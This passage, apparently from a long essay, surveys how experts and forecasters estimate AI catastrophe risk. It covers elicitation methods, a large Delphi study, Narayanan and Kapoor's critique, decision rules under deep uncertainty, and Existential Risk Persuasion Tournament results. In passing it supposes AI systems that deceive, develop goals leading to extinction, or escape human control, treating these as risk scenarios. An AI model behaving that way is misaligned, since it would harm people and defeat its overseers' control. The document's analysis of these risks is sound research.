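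Calleo has found another problem, which could be serious for AI. The calibration score treats test questions as independent, and often they aren't. Suppose an organiser tests AI experts on the results of 20 AI exams this year. If progress turns out faster than nearly everyone expected, experts who made one mistake will seem to have made 20. In Calleo's simulations, a check that should have failed 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. He estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Eli's 20 questions were likewise worth only 12 independent ones, his calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06 and his weight from 1% to 8%.

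The model also takes a lot of work, as Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. It best suits narrow parts of AI risk, such as how often a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds, because organisers can find enough test questions close to the real one, which nobody can do for the end of civilisation.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports an unusually large Delphi study. The study divided AI risk into 24 kinds and recruited people from 37 countries who worked on AI's harms. Participants chose the kinds they knew about and rated only those, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as now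 and once assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with other people's comments and summaries of them. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds.

Assuming the world carries on as now, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Assuming pragmatic efforts, both averages fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. After the rounds, experts still differed sharply in how much probability they gave to a catastrophe on several risks with no historical record, including misaligned AI.

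These numbers are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was low, but dividing the question among specialists may also have raised them. People rated the risks they had chosen to work on, and the organisers admit that these people may be especially worried about those risks. The order changed when everyone could choose their top three worries from the whole list. Relying too heavily on AI ranked 8th among these worries, but 20th for severity when rated by people who knew about it. So specialists don't always exaggerate their own subject, though the two questions measured somewhat different things.

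A bigger limitation is that the study divides the question and never combines the answers. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon, so adding up the probabilities would count some catastrophes twice. The organisers didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, and they warn readers not to infer it. Participants also had to guess which policies "pragmatic" meant, and may have pictured very different ones. An official could use the results to decide which risks to look at first, but a generalist can't learn from them how likely a catastrophe is overall.

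### An elicitation on cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues did try to put the parts back together, by building models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's fake invoices to espionage by a leading state. Each model has four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful one does. They break the chance of success down further into as many as 14 steps, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. They estimated each factor without AI and then asked how much AI would change it.

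They put that question to human experts for only one of the nine, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. For the rest, they used AI models that imitated experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each ingredient on the assumption that the gang had an AI capable of solving a particular test problem, then did the same for harder problems. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value, a level of confidence and written reasons for each. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, then answered again.

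Even so, some answers were inconsistent. One expert gave a figure for the world with AI that was only a third of the starting figure for the world without it, and seems to have ignored the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how hard a problem the AI could solve. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

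A low score doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, because the outlier may know something the others don't. The other two slips are harder to excuse, though anyone who had to produce 50 estimates might make one. They also support decomposition, because if each expert had given only a single figure for the total damage, nobody could have spotted that one of them had overlooked the starting point.

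The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The models suggest that the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the Lewis review is another reason not to.

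### People who can talk to both sides

The nine specialists needed to understand both cybersecurity and AI, and Murray and colleagues say they had few candidates to choose from. Jackson and colleagues heard the same complaint at a workshop of 22 people who work on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy. Participants said experts with deep knowledge of a field such as biology or security are scarce, those who also know enough about AI are even rarer, and meaningful estimates need people with both kinds of knowledge.

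Murray helped write both of these reports, so they are not independent evidence. He, Jackson and two of her co-authors also contributed to the 272-expert study. This overlap is a sign of how few people do this work. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, which should ease the shortage.

The shortage weakens the case for dividing the question because, as Ballantyne warned, narrower questions can still span several fields. Someone also has to decide what the parts are, explain each specialist's question to her, and notice when one answer undermines another.

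Such a person needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its members do. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with those who do the work. An experienced science journalist or the manager of a large laboratory may have it for several fields in which they couldn't carry out an experiment.

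Collins tested the idea on himself. For about three decades he had studied physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing their physics. He and one of the physicists each answered a set of questions about the subject, and nine others in the field then tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

Collins, Evans and colleagues also ran imitation games. Colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally while judges questioned them in writing. The judges found them very hard to catch, presumably because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives. The judges did much better at catching people who pretended to have perfect pitch. This fits the theory that fluency comes from long exposure, since few people grow up surrounded by talk about perfect pitch.

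These tests show that a person can learn to talk like an expert without being able to do an expert's work. They don't show that Collins would have caught a mistake in the physicists' calculations. But some of the mistakes that matter when people combine fields show up in conversation. An interactional expert in virology who heard that an AI model had passed a virology test might well ask whether the test was multiple choice.

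It would be hard for one person to become fluent in every relevant field. Collins needed many years to become fluent in one small branch of physics, and AI risk draws on at least six large fields. A team could share the work, with one member fluent in biology and AI, another in economics and politics, and so on. The team's readers would still have to judge whether its members were fluent, which is difficult, since even physicists couldn't pick out the sociologist in the gravitational-wave test.

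### Risks that belong to nobody

Critics can object that the worst risks may span several fields, so that no specialist is responsible for them. Murray and colleagues' models cover the attacker in detail but include little about how defenders would respond. A security specialist can judge whether a new defence works, but an economist is needed to judge whether small companies would pay for it. The 272-expert study lists competition between AI developers as one of its 24 risks, although much of the harm from a race would come through the other risks, for instance when a company rushes to release a system with dangerous capabilities.

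The number of connections also grows faster than the number of parts. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities in a model form 10 pairs that can be related, and ten quantities form 45. Six fields form 15 pairs. Most current models leave out these connections and treat the parts as independent, which can badly distort the total.

One reply from people who favour decomposition is to turn the borders into questions and give them to the people Watson calls neighbours. For example, someone who has sold security software to small companies could estimate how many would buy a new defence. This works for borders the organisers have thought of.

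Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models that divide the question differently. If the models produce similar answers, people can be somewhat more confident in them. If they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Two models may also give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguards first, which is often all a government with a limited budget needs to know. But if the same small group of people builds all the models, the models will probably have the same gaps.

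Another reply is to treat the result as a minimum. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods produce a minimum in practice, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. The total would be a minimum if gaps were the only source of error, but the specialists might also overestimate the parts they know, which could make the total too high despite what it leaves out. The Lewis review had the same difficulty with reactors, and couldn't determine whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk.

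The best reply is that people who don't divide the question have the same gaps. Someone who says 4% without showing any working has also had to assume something about how defenders would respond, but nobody else can see what. A model at least lets an economist notice that it leaves out her subject. This helps only if people examine its parts, and most readers of the Reactor Safety Study looked at the summary instead. Murray and colleagues also accept that their method can't estimate the threat from kinds of attack that nobody has imagined yet, since there is no step to ask a specialist about and no past rate to start from.

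## The view that these probabilities should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think extinction by AI is like those unimagined attacks, in that nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not act on such estimates. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to people forecasting extinction as research or to guide private decisions. But they think a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecast of 3% is a weak justification unless the forecasters can explain how they arrived at it.

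### Three ways to back up a number

If two people said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past frequencies, a theory, or her own record of skill.

Past frequencies work well for car insurance. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, a difference it can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

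A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computing power as a brain, but they have to guess how much a brain uses. Their estimates also wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

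The remaining reason to trust these probabilities would be the skill of the forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an outsider can't choose between the two groups by their records, because someone who is excellent at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting aliens.

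They also argue that no forecasting record could reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. The first reports it exactly, and the second does too, except that he never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

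The trillion figure comes mostly from the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and if all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, fewer than a thousand would do. An even simpler check is to look at one forecaster's record. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she probably exaggerates. People could therefore detect the habit on ordinary rare events, but they can't find 300 events like extinction by AI, so the argument about elections and aliens still holds without the trillion figure.

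Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason is the self-selection of people who already worry about AI. Another is the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether to say 0.01% or 1% may say 1% to reduce the possible penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom have been relying on high estimates and so have the burden of proof.

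An error in estimating a small probability can have large consequences. If billions of lives are at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. For people who also count everyone who might ever be born, a far smaller risk would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

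### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They describe these policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They don't expect people who fear superintelligence to accept this view, or evidence to settle the dispute soon.

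A compromise between the two camps may not work, because some defences against one danger make another worse. If governments license only a few companies to build powerful AI, they can watch those companies closely, which would help against a superintelligence. But the same policy concentrates power. Releasing models openly spreads power but would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor look first for "no regret" policies, which should help whichever camp is right. These include hiring technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to report accidents and building early-warning systems. More cautiously, they also recommend promoting competition and open models. This recommendation depends on their being right about AI, since they admit it could backfire if AI became hard to control.

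Narayanan and Kapoor would also spend money on reducing the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the question with more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a speculative risk in the same way, because the true risk might be zero and research could help show whether it is. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade would be different, because it mostly reflects how events might unfold, which no measurement can settle in advance.

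*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) applies this approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that openly released models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would delay misuse only briefly. It favors helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own systems, and having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

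They concede that this takes laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of it. This matters because a policy that would help in every scenario has no effect if nobody carries it out. If the restrictions do gain a few months, that time may be worth having while the slower work gets done.

### A review of AI forecasting

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND in April 2026, agrees with much of this diagnosis. Language models wrote most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. Nobody can score forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because by the review's definition it hasn't arrived. The review also questions whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

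The review also found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI researchers should get relative to superforecasters, since each group lacks the other's expertise. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who does use the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. They base that claim on past research in which trained forecasters beat specialists, but the research was mostly about politics, and by their own argument about elections and aliens it shouldn't settle who forecasts AI better.

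Experts' older predictions give little reason for confidence either. The review cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets, so the analysis is weaker evidence against a careful modern forecast. It also concerns dates, not the chance of extinction.

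RAND draws a milder conclusion than Narayanan and Kapoor. It recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. It also recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate the probability of an event with and without a particular policy. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't know whether any policy would change that. But making conditional forecasts would require the same skill that nobody has yet demonstrated.

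### Every decision implies a threshold

A government can ignore the forecasts, but it still has to accept or reject each proposed safety measure. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the loss from an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would otherwise cost $10 trillion. If its probability is *p*, the measure saves an average of

*p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion,

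which is more than $10 billion whenever *p* is above 1%. If officials want to keep average losses as low as possible, adopting the measure only makes sense if they think the probability is above 1%, and rejecting it only makes sense if they think it is lower. This is true even if they never mention a number.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of calculation, called break-even analysis, in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). When an agency can't put a figure on a benefit, it can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) adapts one of his examples, a project that would bring in $60 million, cost $55 million and kill a thousand sea otters. Rejecting it makes sense only if an otter is worth at least $5,000. Many people could judge whether an otter is worth more than that, even though few could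 say what one is worth.

If a measure costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of a loss *L*, the break-even probability is *C* / (*rL*). Small changes in the assumptions can have a large effect on it.

| Cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1/10 | $10 trillion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 1/100 | $10 trillion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1/10 | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
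| $200 billion | 1/10 | $10 trillion | 20% |
| $10 billion | less than zero | any | none |

In the last row the measure makes the catastrophe worse, so no probability could justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor could base their answer on this row, because they think restricting AI might increase the risk of catastrophe. If it does, the debate over whether *p* is 0.4% or 3% is about the wrong number. A commenter on their 2024 essay raised a related problem. The formula should use the probability of catastrophe without the measure, which is easy to define for an asteroid. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what the world without safety measures would look like.

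This answer is most persuasive about bans and licences. It is less persuasive about the screening of synthetic DNA orders, because screening is very unlikely to make an epidemic more probable, but Narayanan and Kapoor support screening anyway.

### Using a range

People who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it even without knowing how likely each figure is.

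*High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, a post by a doctoral researcher, suggests working out the thresholds at which the best policy would change before estimating the probability of catastrophe. If the same policy would be best for any probability from 10% to 90%, and everyone's estimate falls in that range, there is no point in arguing about the exact figure. If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, more research may be worthwhile.

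Suppose estimates of the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe ranged from 0.25% to 12%, as the middle half of the AI experts' answers about extinction did in the tournament. A measure that prevents a tenth of the loss would be worth taking if it cost less than $2.5 billion and not worth taking if it cost more than $120 billion. The choice would depend on who was right only if the cost fell between those amounts.

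Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the ends of the range have no better foundation than the middle. The middle half of a group's estimates also leaves out the other half, and the true probability may lie outside it. In Sunstein's terms, the uncertainty may be unbounded, and he agrees that break-even analysis fails when the costs and benefits could both be anything from nothing to enormous. A range is therefore most useful for cheap measures, which would pass a break-even test even if the true probability were several times lower than the bottom of the range.

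### The judgement that remains

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, objects in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. When they call a risk negligible, or say that restricting AI would probably increase it, they rely on a model of the future. Hickman asks how much it would increase, and which range of estimates their preferred policies are compatible with. A reader of their essay similarly asked how they can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it.

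Hickman also thinks words are too vague to express these probabilities. People disagree widely about what "very unlikely" means. But numbers don't remove the problem entirely. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave a 15% chance of doom as a sign of her optimism, which bewildered people who thought 15% was terrifyingly high.

Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to catch, as a slip in Hickman's own essay illustrates. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, he would raise his estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe alone comes to one in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. If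 he had said only that the risk was negligible but that an attack would worry him, no one could have caught the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this. Their rule is that someone who wants the state to forbid something needs better grounds than someone who wants it left alone, so their rough judgement that the risk is low needs less support than a ban would. Many people find that rule attractive, but it rests on a view about freedom that evidence about forecasting can't establish. People who would die in a catastrophe could say that the state also owes them a justification for letting companies take the risk.

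### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities or on a model that would produce them. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that leaving a catastrophe out of the calculation for that reason can badly distort the result. One alternative is to compare how policies would perform in several scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

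The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for this, called minimax regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. In this invented example, the losses are in billions of dollars and include the cost of the policy and any benefits of AI that it gives up.

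| Policy | AI stays manageable | Criminals misuse AI | People lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Resilience | 50 | 300 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict the strongest models | 1,500 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Resilience, then restriction if warning signs appear | 100 | 350 | 2,400 | 400 |

If people lose control of AI, restriction has the smallest loss, 2,000, so resilience has a regret of 1,000. If AI stays manageable, restriction has a regret of 1,500, because doing nothing would have led to no loss. The policy in the last row has the smallest maximum regret only if the warning comes in time. If the warning comes too late and the loss is 3,050, the regret is 1,050, slightly more than for resilience alone.

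Under the maximin rule, an official instead compares only the worst outcome of each policy and picks the least bad. Here that means restriction, since its worst loss of 2,000 is the smallest of the four. But restriction has a lower average loss than resilience alone only if the probability of losing control is nearly 60% or higher. An official who chooses maximin because she doesn't trust probabilities might therefore pick the policy that suits someone who thinks loss of control is more likely than not.

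Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses many more scenarios. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In the example, they would find that resilience fails when people lose control of AI, and might add the plan to restrict models if warning signs appear.

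RAND's review suggests possible signs, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. It also warns against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several milestones that people once thought remarkable, and policy barely changed.

These methods still depend on analysts' judgement about which scenarios to include. If analysts drop the loss-of-control scenario because they think it too speculative, maximin leads them to choose resilience instead of restriction. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can fairly ask whether a policy is robust if it was tested only against futures its supporters find plausible.

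### Precaution and its risks

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is conclusive. Its weak versions are common sense, and people follow them when they buy smoke detectors. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* criticises a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

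The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, which Sunstein discusses. Suppose one option gets you either $100 or a bullet, and another either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second seems wise. Gardiner borrows three conditions for such caution from John Rawls: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

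AI may meet the first and third conditions, but the second is doubtful, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what advanced AI could discover. Sunstein's main objections are that avoiding the worst case can be very costly, can mean giving up huge benefits, and can create new risks. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, partly because it feared criminals would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption later made online banking possible and became the basis of digital security. Restricting AI could similarly keep useful tools from defenders, or leave a few companies or governments with dangerous amounts of power.

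A supporter of precaution can answer that slower medical progress and concentrated power are bad but usually reversible, while extinction is not. This is a good reason to give extinction more weight than other losses, but it doesn't settle what to do if a restriction might also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. The precautionary principle then supports both adopting the restriction and avoiding it, unless someone can judge which danger is greater.

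## Whose forecasts about AI have been right so far

Judging which danger is greater means making a forecast, so it helps a generalist to know whose forecasts about AI have been accurate. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which McCluskey took part. Some of their forecasts can now be checked, and the institute has since run several more studies of the same disagreement.

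### The tournament of 2022

The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and people at think tanks who studied existential risk in general. The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and made their final forecasts.

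Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the organisers tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what others would say.

In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive. The first two rows give the median for all the experts, and the last two give the median for the AI experts.

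| Event before 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which have little in common with AI technically. So part of the difference between worried and calm forecasters is probably their general view of how fragile the world is. A generalist who adopts an expert's estimate for AI also adopts some of that expert's general view.

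Months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some of them later blamed the format. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous people, spent about 90 minutes on a forecast about pandemics. Comments usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant no longer remembered the details well.

The expert group was also unusual. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the experts' medians may well overstate how worried specialists in general were.

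The wording of the questions is another reason for caution. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages had an enormous effect on the answers, which critics of the institute have cited. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the estimates in dispute are 3% and 0.38%.

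### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the forecasters did. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on well-known tests, or benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

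| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Scored as a plain yes-or-no question, those forecasts would have earned Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

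Goldman's point about independent testimony also applies to these results. On each of the four benchmarks, the experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the combined ratio in the experts' favour is probably closer to 3 than to 65. If the results were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

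Even that lead may not have come from knowing more about AI. The tournament also asked about green technology, and there the experts were further from the truth:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.
- Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

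People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly. That would make their forecasts look accurate for AI but too optimistic for hydrogen. Six results are too few to establish this, and it wouldn't excuse the superforecasters, who underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen.

Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

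However, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. On short-range questions like these, a generalist would therefore have gained far more by combining many people's forecasts than by working out which group to trust.

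### Accuracy and views about extinction

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with it.

A correlation near zero could mean that skill at short-range forecasting has nothing to do with views on extinction. It could also mean that the study was too small or its measure of skill too rough. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before it stands out from chance, and luck weakens whatever correlation is really there. Suppose better forecasters do worry less, and true skill has a correlation of −0.3 with estimates of extinction. If scores on 38 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with true skill,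 the expected correlation between scores and estimates is

0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15,

which a study of this size would fail to detect about half the time.

The accuracy score also combined several subjects, so a person who foresaw the olympiad result could lose that advantage on carbon capture. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but a handful of questions affected by the same surprise is not a good test. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate forecasters believe about extinction.

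An earlier result seemed to favour the sceptics. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the debate better. But superforecasters made up more than half of those who signed up and a larger share of those who stayed, so participants with typical superforecaster views could have predicted well just by assuming that others agreed with them.

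A reader of the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, and Metaculus both give higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample, chosen partly because it stood out. Still, it shows that forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

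### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other's arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to address this by having 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, a method called adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested some of that group's members.

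The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky about AI, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then they looked together for cruxes, which in this study were questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

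The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to new AI systems. But the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap between them, and their other forecasts point to better ones.

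| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups' forecasts nearly agreed on both powerful AI and severe harm. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of the fields that matter to the economy. Severe harm covered extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups disagreed most about speed. Sceptics thought that AI would exceed human ability this century but take centuries more to displace people. They also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought that killing everyone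 would remain hard, and expected society to respond better.

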